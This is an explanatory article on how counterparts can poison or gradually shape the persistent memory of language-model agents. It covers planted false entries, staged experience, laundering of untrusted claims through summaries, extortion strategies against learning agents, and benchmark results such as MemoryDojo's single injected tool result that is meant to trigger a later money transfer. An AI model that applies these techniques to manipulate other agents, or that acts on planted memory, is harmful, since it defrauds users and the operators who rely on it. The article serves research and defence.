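# Persistent memory and the gradual steering of language-model agents by those they deal with

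## How do language-model agents remember, and who can write to their memory?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model not only produces text but also uses software tools to take actions, such as searching the web, reading mail, placing orders or bargaining with other parties. Many agents now have persistent memory, which is text or data they store in one session and can read in later ones, without any change to the model itself. Assistants use it to recall a user's preferences, and agents that work on one job for weeks use it to keep track of what they have done.

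A counterpart is any party other than the agent's own user or operator whose words or actions can reach its memory, such as a seller, a website, the author of a document or another firm's agent. When a counterpart gets false or manipulative content into the memory store, security researchers call it memory poisoning. A counterpart's influence can also build up slowly, through dealings that the agent records accurately.

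### Why developers add memory

The model underneath an agent keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. An agent seems to remember earlier messages in a chat mostly because the model receives them again each time. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

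An agent can reread its whole transcript only while it fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year. The software dropped the oldest exchanges whenever the transcript reached 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which happened 1,495 times over 90 runs. Of the dropped text, the agent kept only what it had copied into a notebook of at most 20 entries.

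Convenience is another reason. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a product announcement, promises users that they will have less to re-explain, so that if they mention once that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts from the new date. Memory can also make an agent better at its job. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) built a simulation in which six countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares, and scored each country on an index of economic health. Over 20 successive episodes, their agent's final score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that carried nothing over between episodes reached 65.2. The result comes from one agent of the researchers' own design, run with three random seeds, so the size of the gain may differ in other systems.

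### The cycle of write, retrieval and use

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, describe a memory system with two operations. In slightly simplified notation:

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, session t)

c_t = r(M_{t-1}, request)

Here M_t is the content of the store after session t. The first line describes writing. When a session ends, an update procedure U takes the old store and the record of the session (the request, the agent's actions, the tool outputs and the final answer) and produces the new store. U can involve substantial processing, such as extracting facts, merging entries or linking new notes to old ones. The second line describes retrieval. Before session t begins, a procedure r takes the store from the previous session and the new request and selects the context c_t, which the software gives to the model with the request.

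Products do not always keep to this timetable. Claude's consumer version now writes during the chat, where it used to summarize afterwards, and with Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a component for developers, the agent opens its memory files when it needs them instead of loading everything at the start. The dependence is the same either way. If a seller makes a claim in the third session and then falls silent, the claim can affect the ninth session only if the system stored it, brought it back, and the model acted on it. These are the stages of write, retrieval and use, and for any one later session their chances multiply:

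P(effect) = P(write) × P(retrieval, given write) × P(use, given retrieval)

With even odds at each stage, an entry would affect one later session in eight.

The last factor is easy to overlook. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of personalization, describes an agent that can report a user's pollen allergy when asked but ignores it when planning a spring outing. In the shop simulation, Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing the price down as the year went on, although they could record what they had paid before.

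All of this happens without training, which changes a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody can read those numbers and find the sentence that caused a habit, so a text store is easier to inspect. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) compares memory held as text, in weights, in a model's hidden states and in external files, and notes that people can inspect or correct some of these forms more easily than others. In the hosted agent service documented in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each memory is a document that the operator can read, edit or delete, and the operator can return to an earlier version after any change. Storing memory as text also makes it easier for a counterpart to influence the agent, because the counterpart needs no access to training, only a sentence or an event that the agent will write down.

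### What the stores hold

Memory systems differ in how much they keep of what a counterpart says, and in what form. Mem0, one of five systems that Yang and colleagues compared, uses a language model to extract separate facts from a session, so a long exchange with a seller may be reduced to a line about the usual price. A-MEM stores notes, adds descriptive tags and links related notes, so a search that finds one note can also return those linked to it. Graphiti builds a knowledge graph, in which points represent people, firms and things, and lines represent the relations between them. Its search returns the relations, so a sentence can be stored in the underlying record without ever reaching the model.

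Other designs load some memory into every session. Letta does this with a small core memory and keeps larger stores separately. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede any conversation) at the start of each session. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, contrast this with OpenClaw, another agent system, which reads memory only when it calls a search tool. An entry that is always loaded reaches the model without having to be retrieved by a search.

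After HERMES finishes an unfamiliar task or recovers from an error, it can also save the steps it took as a reusable procedure, called a skill, which can be revised after later runs. Dash and colleagues consider a counterpart's influence on skills more consequential than its influence on stored facts, because a skill directs what the agent does, while a stored fact only informs its reasoning.

The partner profile is the most compact kind of store. TACTIC, the agent in the trade simulation, keeps estimates of each opponent's trustworthiness, predictability and tendency to concede, which it updates by fixed rules. It also keeps records of past deals, which it filters by partner and product and then ranks by how well each deal turned out once the goods had moved. A partner's most successful deals are therefore near the top of the list when the next negotiation opens.

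### Routes of entry

Conversation is the simplest route into an agent's memory. A supplier who bargains by chat puts offers, excuses and promises directly into the transcript that the write step draws on.

Tool results and web pages reach the agent while it is working on another task. Yang and colleagues describe an email that misstates where a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the supposed preference may apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

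Some stores serve several agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a company-wide store that is read-only and separate stores for each user that accept writes. Stores in that service are writable by default, and the documentation warns that malicious content from an untrusted source could be written to one and then read by later sessions as trusted memory. If a shared store is writable, a counterpart who has dealt with one agent can reach others it has never dealt with. There is less evidence about this route than about the others. Dash and colleagues, for instance, excluded memory shared between users from their study.

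The least obvious way to write to an agent's memory is through the agent's own summaries. When a transcript nears its length limit or a session ends, many systems have the model summarize what happened and save the summary. Dash and colleagues point out that the instructions for this step typically do not ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. A seller's claim that was quoted in the transcript can then appear in the summary as a plain statement in the agent's own words. This loss of an untrusted origin is known as laundering.

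Memory entries also differ in who chooses their wording. In what Dash and colleagues call a direct write, outside text contains an instruction to remember something, and the agent stores it as given. In an inferred write, the model selects what to keep, either under a standing policy to save useful information, while summarizing, or when turning a finished task into a skill. The counterpart can't dictate an inferred entry but can supply the material the model selects from.

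### A purchasing agent and its supplier

An agent might buy packaging for a small manufacturer from the same supplier every Monday and write a note after each deal. In the first week, the supplier opens at €12.00 a case and comes down to €10.80 after four rounds. The note records both prices, the number of rounds, the on-time delivery, and the supplier's remark that raw materials are getting more expensive. The following Monday, the user asks for another 200 cases. Retrieval matches the request to the note, and the agent treats €10.80 as the going rate and opens a little below it. Ten weeks later, the memory store may hold ten such notes, or a single merged line recording that this supplier is reliable and usually settles near €10.80.

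The supplier has never had access to the agent's memory store, but it chose its opening quote, how quickly it made concessions, whether it delivered on time and what reason it gave for its price. These make up nearly all of the agent's note. The manufacturer decides what the agent should record, how retrieval works, and whether the agent asks anyone else for a quote. If the agent never does, its idea of a fair price for packaging comes entirely from the supplier.

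The shop simulation contains a close parallel involving prices. For one product, the supplier Ridge Express quotes ¥149.81 but will accept as little as ¥101.27, a floor the agent never sees. The simulation does not automatically show the agent its closed deals again, so the agent has to keep its own price history. The software does give each supplier a record of its past sales. An honest supplier never sells below its floor, so the best price so far is an upper bound on that floor, and a careful buyer should start the next round at or below that price.

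However, 152 of the 576 suppliers are fraudulent, and some of these raise their price floor towards one and a half times the honest one. Where an honest floor would be ¥100, an agent that keeps careful notes could settle on a figure near ¥150, even though every entry is correct. Other fraudulent suppliers ship defective goods, which mix with everyone else's stock in the warehouse, so the agent sees returns rise but cannot tell from the return rate which supplier is responsible. The fraudulent suppliers follow scripts and do not adapt to what the agent has written down, so the simulation includes no seller that deliberately tries to shape the agent's record.

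### Planted falsehoods and staged experience

The packaging supplier could influence the agent in two quite different ways. It could plant a false entry, for example by sending a document that describes the supplier as the manufacturer's approved sole source, in the hope that the agent files this as company policy. The attacks that Dash and colleagues classify include invented facts of this kind and fabricated records of past tasks that supposedly went well.

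A supplier could also stage real events for the agent to record. It could fill three small orders early and at a good price, which the agent would accurately note before placing a large order. This is shaping, which means acting now to change what another agent learns and so influence its later behaviour. It requires no access to the agent's memory store beyond what ordinary business provides.

Checking works against a false memory but largely fails against a staged experience. Anyone who looked at the manufacturer's list of approved suppliers would see that the policy was false. But the three early deliveries did happen, so no ledger will contradict them. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey on tracing what agents do and why, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a false memory item can cause an action without being evidence for anything. A staged experience is evidence for a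 claim about the past. Any error arises when the agent treats that past as a fair sample of what the supplier will do when more money is at stake.

Partner profiles show how such experience adds up. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran series of negotiations among five parties, one of which secretly wanted no agreement. The only thing an agent carried from one game to the next was a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. Two of their three scoring methods use a moving average:

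new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × z

where z is the agent's rating of the other party's behaviour in the latest game and λ sets how much the past counts. Suppose λ is 0.8 and trust starts at 0.5. Five games with a perfect rating bring it to about 0.84, and one game with the worst possible rating then takes it down to 0.67, still well above where it began. The other party never touches the formula, but its conduct supplies z. In the experiments the agents did pick out the obstructive party within a few games. That party's aim was to prevent agreement in every game, though, which is probably easier to spot than someone who behaves well for five games first.

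The two methods can overlap. A counterpart may arrange a task so that the agent carries out an unnecessary step that serves the counterpart. A system such as HERMES may then save the whole sequence as a skill, which accurately records what the agent did, including the planted step.

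## Why would a patient counterpart try to shape what an agent learns?

If the packaging supplier fills three small orders early and cheaply to shape the agent's notes, it gives up some margin on each order and recovers it only if those notes lead to better orders later. Game theorists have worked out when this kind of investment pays off in exchanges much simpler than a supply contract.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

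In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, so two players who think only about the current round end up with 1 point each. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did last time, and cooperating may then earn more overall.

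Researchers generally assumed that neither player could dictate an unfair split in the repeated game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can. Their extortion strategies make cooperation the other side's best reply while the extorter takes the larger share of the gains. The extorter picks a factor χ and plays so that, over the long run,

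extorter's average − 1 = χ × (other player's average − 1)

The 1 is what each side gets from mutual defection, so the equation divides up whatever the two earn above that level. It holds however the other player behaves. The extorter needs to remember only the last round, and its whole strategy consists of four probabilities. With a factor of 3, Press and Dyson give these:

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
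|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| The extorter cooperated, the other defected | 1/2 |
| The extorter defected, the other cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose an agent cooperates in every round against this strategy. If v is the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates, then in the long run

v = (11/13) × v + (7/26) × (1 − v)

and v comes to 7/11. The agent gets 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 points in 7 rounds out of 11 and 5 points in the other 4, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Measured from 1, the extorter's gain is three times the agent's. If the agent always defects instead, the extorter stops cooperating after the first round of mutual defection and never starts again, which leaves both at 1.

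The same probabilities give the results in between, for an agent that cooperates at random in a fixed share of rounds:

| Rounds in which the agent cooperates | Agent's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| All | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The more the agent cooperates, the higher its own average score. An agent that tries different levels of cooperation, accurately records its score at each, and moves towards whichever scored best will therefore end up cooperating all the time, for 1.91 points a round. Its own results give it no reason to stop, because it would score less by defecting, but it gets well below the 3 points that each side would get from mutual cooperation.

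Press and Dyson also simulated this kind of learning. They set the factor at 5 and let the other player adjust its strategy in small steps that raised its own score. They tried ten versions, which differed in how easily the player could change each part of its strategy. In all ten, the extorter reached its maximum of 3.94, while the learner got 1.59. Press and Dyson had no proof that learning always leads to these scores, although many more runs gave the same result.

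People can be in the learner's position too. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), human subjects played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs scored higher than they would have through mutual cooperation. Subjects who know their opponent is a machine may see less point in punishing it.

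### Why patience matters, and what limits the extorter

An extorter has to wait for the other side to learn. Suppose the agent begins by defecting in every round and its cooperation rises steadily to 100% over 100 rounds. The extorter averages about 2.5 points per round during that time, half a point less than mutual cooperation would have earned it, so it ends up about 50 points behind. It then earns 0.73 points more per round than a fair partner would, and needs roughly 70 more rounds to catch up. A counterpart that expects only a handful of dealings has no reason to try this, and if an operator wiped the agent's memory every 100 rounds, the extorter would never make up its loss.

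The extorter can also demand only so much, because it has to leave the agent some gain from cooperating. As the factor grows, the extorter's best average approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, but the agent's average falls towards 1, at which point the agent gains nothing by cooperating.

An agent could also refuse the extorter's terms. Press and Dyson distinguish a player that merely improves its own score from one that recognizes that the extorter can change its strategy. The second player can defect in the hope of better terms, though this lowers both sides' scores. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) makes roughly this case for what it calls unbending strategies. Refusal is useless against an extorter that has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, and a buying agent often can't tell whether a supplier has done so.

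A related strategy in the same paper is closer to animal training. A player can fix the other side's average score at any level from 1 to 3, whatever the other side does, by choosing how likely it is to cooperate after each outcome. For example, a player that cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.4 after either mixed outcome and 0.2 after mutual defection holds the other side to an average of exactly 2 points. The player can reward some habits and penalize others by switching between such settings. Press and Dyson suggest that the reward could depend on any property of the other player's last 1,000 moves, even one unrelated to cooperation.

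These strategies don't have to be hostile. When the extortion factor is 1, the family includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and gives both players the same average score. If both players know how to set each other's scores, they can agree to set them at 3, after which neither gains by defecting.

### What an agent has to remember for this to work

Whether truthful notes lead an agent to cooperate depends on whether it compares single rounds or whole sessions. Against the factor-3 extorter, the agent that cooperates half the time averaged 0.88 points in rounds where it cooperated and 2.17 in rounds where it defected. If it compares single rounds, it will conclude that defecting earns more, and its score will drift down to 1 point. If it compares whole sessions, it will find that it scored higher in those where it cooperated more. The extorter's rewards arrive in later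 rounds, so only an agent that compares results over longer periods responds to them. The packaging agent files one note for each completed deal and rereads its notes as a series, which is closer to comparing sessions.

Press and Dyson prove that when the same game repeats indefinitely, an agent with a long memory can't beat an extorter that remembers only one round. The extorter reacts only to the previous round, so the scores depend only on how often the agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes. Averaging those rates over everything else the agent remembers gives a one-round strategy with exactly the same scores.

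Persistent memory still matters despite this theorem, which concerns the score that a given strategy earns. Memory affects which strategy an agent adopts. An agent that forgot everything between sessions would start each one from the same default, and a counterpart couldn't teach it anything lasting. The theorem also assumes that the available moves and payoffs never change. A buyer that learns from its old notes that it has been overpaying and switches suppliers has made a move that the prisoner's dilemma does not include.

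### Learning rules that a counterpart can exploit

Some forms of shaping need more than the two moves available in the prisoner's dilemma. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much one player (the leader) can earn in any repeated game against an opponent (the learner) that follows a standard learning rule.

Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. It is what the leader earns if it openly commits to a way of playing, possibly a random mixture of moves, and the learner then gives its best reply. A leader can earn this much without clever timing, so any surplus comes from how the other side learns.

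The standard measure of how well a learner does is its regret:

regret = (total from the best single option, played throughout) − (total actually earned)

Both totals use the moves the leader actually made. A learning rule is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Under mild assumptions, a leader can earn almost the Stackelberg value against any such learner. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has only two options, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the leader can't earn more than that value, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round.

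A no-regret learner is safe from extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. In every round where it cooperated, it would have earned 1 or 2 points more by defecting against the same move, so it can keep its regret low only by almost always defecting. It avoids exploitation by ignoring how its moves affect the other side's later moves, so it also gives up the gains from cooperation.

With three options, the protection disappears for a common class of learners, called mean-based, which nearly always pick the option with the best running total so far. This class includes popular algorithms such as multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the totals before picking the highest. Deng and colleagues give a small game in which such a learner loses out. In the version below, the leader's payoff comes first in each cell, and 0.02 stands for any very small gain.

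| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the leader loses 2 points. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 against any reply. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

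Now suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner keeps a running total of what each option would have earned:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | −500 | 0 |
| 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 |

During the first half, the learner settles on Left. Soon after the switch, Right overtakes Left in total points. Mid is now the best reply, worth 1 point a round, but it lost 500 points in the first half and takes the rest of the game to recover them. The learner plays Right for about 490 rounds, and the leader collects 2 points in each. The leader therefore averages about 1 point a round over the whole game, whereas open commitment would have earned it nothing.

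The learner has done fine by the usual measure, since its total is about 0 and no single option would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds. Its running totals are all accurate. The leader made Mid look bad while doing so didn't reduce its own payoff, then profited for as long as the earlier results outweighed the later ones in those totals.

Something similar could happen with the packaging agent's inspections of deliveries. If the supplier ships flawless cases for a year, every inspection costs money and finds nothing, so the agent's notes record steadily worse results from inspecting. If quality then drops, inspecting would be worthwhile immediately, but an agent that goes by its average results would take months to notice.

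A stricter standard, no-swap-regret, closes this gap. For each option, it tests whether another would have done better in the rounds where the learner chose that option. The learner above fails badly, since playing Mid wherever it played Right would have earned it about 490 points.

A short proof shows why the stricter standard protects a learner. The rounds can be grouped by the option the learner played, and in each group the leader's moves form some mixture. If swap regret is negligible, each option the learner used for a substantial share of the game must have been close to the best reply to the mixture it faced. The leader could have obtained the same reply by openly committing to that mixture, so it earned no more in those rounds than the Stackelberg value. Adding up the groups gives the same limit for the whole game, so the leader earns nothing extra by changing its behaviour over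 time.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary. Against any learning rule without it, a leader can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value in at least one game. The same learner may not be exploitable in other games, and nobody knows how often ordinary commercial dealings have the structure that makes exploitation possible.

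The guarantee is also weaker in practice. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the leader's advantage can shrink very slowly, so a learner may lose a lot before the guarantee protects it. No-swap-regret is also not enough, the paper adds, in games with private information or games played over several moves. Bargaining over a price usually has both features.

The leader may also not know the game well enough to pick the right commitment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which, against a mean-based learner, the number of rounds needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of available moves. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the number grows far more slowly, so the rule that protects the learner from exploitation can make it easier for the leader to find its best open commitment. Facing several learners at once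 can also reduce the leader's guaranteed payoff. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two learners in which the leader receives less than its Stackelberg value.

Deng and colleagues' description of the learner's state may be the most useful idea in their paper for understanding agents with memory. A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on its list of running totals, so the leader tries to move that list from one region to another by choosing what the learner experiences. They leave open how to compute the best route. An agent that keeps summary scores for its options or partners stores much the same kind of list as text.

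### Shaping between language models

These theorems concern players that follow exact rules. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used a method called ShapeLLM to test whether one language model could learn to shape another. They had copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, play simple games by answering with a single token, such as "C" or "D".

In the baseline, both players were naive learners, which adapt as if the other party were a fixed part of the environment. Each saw a description of the game and the last round's moves, and adjusted its weights after every 20-round game to increase its own score. In the main experiment, one naive learner faced a shaper, which saw running counts of the outcomes across five successive games. The shaper updated its weights only after all five, to maximize its total score over the series. It could therefore benefit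 from a move that lowered its score in one game if that move changed how the other player behaved in the next.

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so a player could average at most 4. The table gives the average points per round after training, from five runs with different random seeds (ten for the Chicken baseline).

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
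|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

Matching pennies is a guessing game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In Chicken, the player who swerves does worse than the one who goes straight, and both suffer badly if neither swerves.

The outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is harsher for the naive learner than extortion would be. With these payoffs, Press and Dyson's formula limits an extorter to 11/3 (about 3.67), because it has to leave the other player better off than mutual defection would. The naive learner here got 0.10, when it could have secured at least 1 by defecting in every round. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady so that the naive learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. A player that hardly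 ever defects gets little evidence of what defection would earn, which probably helps to explain why the learner kept cooperating.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied how cooperative the victim was at the start. The shaper averaged between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma whether the victim initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper had to cooperate for longer before it could exploit victims that began by defecting more.

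The shaper may have won because it had more information. To test this, the researchers gave one of two naive learners the running counts from the current game. In the prisoner's dilemma both players still ended at 1.00, and in matching pennies both stayed near 0. In Chicken the better-informed player came out ahead, at 2.60 against 1.38, but when the researchers changed the labels for the other player's moves, and with them its initial habits, the result reversed to 1.00 against 3.00. Extra information within a game is therefore not enough to explain the shaper's success. It is less clear what would be, since these counts restarted with every game, while the shaper had both a longer record and a longer-term goal.

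Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested only one small model, which could not speak to its opponent, and they adjusted the shaper's training settings from game to game. A supplier would rarely have enough attempts at the same customer to do this.

### When shaping helps both sides

The same method can solve problems that two naive learners can't. In the Stag Hunt, two players get 4 points each if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer, and both players get 1 point if they both do it. Pairs of naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 points. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. The shaper had no incentive to exploit the other player, because its best outcome required the other player to do well.

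Garcia Segura and colleagues also got mutual cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the naive learner's average score rose from 1.00 to 2.86. To do this, they raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so the result shows that a shaper can teach cooperation when it has an incentive to, but is little evidence of whether a selfish one would. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' points, the game's equilibrium moved to one in which the shaper cooperated and the other player defected, so a well-meaning shaper can evidently lose out.

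A supplier that gives faster service to customers who order early is trying to shape what they learn, and both sides may gain. Whether shaping is harmful depends on what the counterpart wants and what the agent could have had elsewhere. The agent's memory of the relationship contains little information about either.

### Adaptation without any change to the weights

The victims in ShapeLLM learned by changing their weights, which an agent with persistent memory does not do. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to persistent memory. They trained small sequence models, which predict the next item in a series as language models do, to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The models saw the full history of the current game and could use it to infer what sort of opponent they faced.

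The researchers first trained a model against a wide range of simple opponents, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating. The model learned to identify an opponent from its moves and to switch to the best reply during the game. They then froze its weights and trained a new model against it. The new model learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate while taking the larger share of the points. Because the frozen model's weights could not change, it could learn from its opponent only through the record of moves it was shown.

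That is significantly closer to the situation of a deployed agent. The frozen model was vulnerable because it was good at adapting to its opponent's behaviour. The extorter could not have steered a model that ignored what its opponent did.

Weis and colleagues then set two extorting models against each other and let both continue to train. Each pushed the other towards more cooperation, both within games and over the course of training, and they ended up cooperating. The same happened when the researchers trained models from scratch against a mixture of simple opponents and other learning models. When the researchers removed the simple opponents, or told each model whom it was facing, the models ended up defecting against each other. The models apparently had to practise working out who their opponent was before they could learn to cooperate. The results come from ten random seeds.

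Commercial agents are unlikely to reach cooperation this way on their own. Mutual pressure led to cooperation because both sides could extort and both kept training. If a manufacturer deploys an agent with fixed weights against a supplier that keeps adjusting its tactics, the situation is the same as in the earlier stage. The agent adapts only within the record it can see, and the supplier learns to exploit that.

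These experiments don't directly test persistent memory. Garcia Segura and colleagues used victims that learned through weight updates, and limited the agents' memory to the context window. Weis and colleagues' victim adapted within a single game and started the next one afresh. A limited search of papers posted since October 2025 found no experiment in which a shaper faced a victim that learned only through notes stored between sessions. Such an experiment may exist, but for now the claim that shaping works through stored memory is inferred from related cases.

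The inference is reasonable but could fail at several points. Notes are a much coarser record than a full game history, and the agent still has to write each note, retrieve it and use it. But a note can last for months, while the record in Weis and colleagues' experiment disappeared after 100 rounds.

### Agents that already learn about their partners

Developers are building agents with the kind of memory that this inference requires. The trade agent that Kong and colleagues built scores its partners and past deals, and it reviews each deal after it goes through. It compares the terms it signed with the goods that actually moved, writes notes about the partner, and extracts a short lesson, such as changing the agenda or asking for a different amount. It can't see its partners' urgency or lowest acceptable terms, so it has to infer them from the partners' behavior.

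*EvolveMAS* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea more widely. Each agent has a separate memory agent that follows the interaction and updates the records. At the end of an episode, the main agent distils the records into profiles of its partners' habits, abilities and reliability, and into general strategies for matters such as negotiation and deciding whom to trust. Both carry over to later episodes. Across six test settings, the system averaged 77.2 out of 100, compared with 69.5 for agents that managed their own memory. In a six-party negotiation, it got an average of 5.40 parties to agree, compared with 4.90.

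Wu and colleagues describe a risk they call memory pollution, in which an agent makes bad decisions because its stored experience is inaccurate. But a check for accuracy would not catch extortion or other staged experience.

Their results from Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, suggest that better memory might help deceivers far more than those trying to detect them. When the system played for the villagers, who have to find the wolves, it won 62% of games, against 58% for agents that managed their own memory. When it played for the wolves, who have to deceive the villagers, its success rate was 70%, against 42% for those agents. This is a single party game, and the comparison may not carry over to business.

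*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which is explicitly connected to the theory. Its agent takes part in repeated price negotiations and uses a second language model to imitate the opponent, based on the record of past negotiations. The agent drafts several possible moves, plays each one out against the imitation and chooses the one with the best outcome. When it is uncertain how the opponent would respond, the second model is instructed to lean towards responses that favour the agent.

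The imitation captures the opponent's average behaviour over time, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the opponent as if it never changed. Their agent is therefore a naive learner. They argue that the underlying rule still copes with changing opponents because it is no-regret, and that its randomness prevents exploitation. But they also note that the rule is equivalent to follow-the-perturbed-leader, which Deng and colleagues list among the mean-based algorithms, and in games with three or more options the randomness does not always prevent exploitation. The language-model version only approximates the rule, so the prediction that it can be exploited still needs testing.

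### Knowing a counterpart and profiting from it

There is good evidence that current language models are poor at this kind of strategy. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms to settle, such as price, delivery time and warranty. In some conditions, they gave one side a ranked summary of the other's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations per condition, using Qwen3-235B as the main model, and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

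In their written reasoning, the models identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. But sellers that knew the buyer's preferences ended up worse off than sellers that didn't, while their buyers did better. The informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. Requiring the models to name a demand for every concession made individual offers look more strategic, but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

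Other results are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Gemini-2.5-Flash models negotiate 20 times in a row with access to their earlier negotiations, and in most pairings the results hardly changed between the first five and the last five. Most of the shop agents that Fan and colleagues tested did no better with their repeat purchases. An agent that doesn't act on its experience is hard to teach, whether or not the teacher means well.

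This weakens the case for worrying about shaping. Today's language models may be bad at shaping others, because a shaper has to turn its knowledge of the other side into a plan that spans many rounds. They may also learn slowly, in which case a patient counterpart would have to wait a long time to benefit from shaping them.

Neither point gives much lasting protection. A counterpart can be a few lines of ordinary software rather than a language model. The extorter in Press and Dyson's example follows four fixed probabilities and doesn't model anyone; only the other side learns. Cosentino and colleagues also found that final agreements depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on what the two sides valued. A buying agent that opens from last week's price, as the packaging agent does, uses an anchor that the supplier helped to set.

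The new memory systems are designed to fix the slowness of current agents. Kong, Wu, Liu and their colleagues all report that their agents make better use of past dealings than simpler ones. If these systems work, buying agents will respond more to what their suppliers do, and suppliers will have more reason to think about what they are teaching the agents.

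## How long does one planted entry last, and how far does it spread?

A counterpart that shapes an agent through real dealings has to keep supplying the experience, while planting a false entry may take only one contact. If the packaging supplier gets a note into the agent's memory that names it as the manufacturer's approved sole source, the supplier can then wait for orders. Its gain depends on how many orders the note affects.

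Published success rates for attacks of this kind run from zero to almost 100%. Much of that spread comes from researchers counting different things.

### What the rates count

Yang and colleagues define the clearest set of measures for their benchmark, MemoryDojo. A run is a series of sessions that share one memory store, and the attacker's text appears in only one session.

| Measure | What it counts |
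|---|---|
| Insertion | Runs in which the store holds the planted content after that session, even reworded or in part |
| Retrieval | Later sessions in which the memory system returns some of that content to the model |
| Later-task reach | Later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted |
| Trajectory reach | Runs in which the agent does so in at least one later session |

Suppose two runs have ten later sessions each, and the agent obeys the planted entry in five sessions of one run and in none of the other. Trajectory reach is then 50% and later-task reach is 25%.

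None of these measures includes the session in which the agent first reads the text. If the agent obeys the text immediately, that is ordinary prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent may store nothing. An agent can also ignore the text at first but store it, then act on it later when it retrieves the text as one of its own notes.

### One entry in five memory systems

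MemoryDojo has 155 series of tasks in four simulated applications: an office workspace, travel planning, banking and the messaging service Slack. Of these, 93 use one application and last 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix all four and last up to 60 sessions, and the final 31 repeat the mixed series with a long history of ordinary conversation already in memory. Yang and colleagues added one piece of text to one tool result, usually in the first session, then let the agent continue working. The text was meant to make the agent do something simple, such as transfer $10 to a particular account or recommend a particular hotel.

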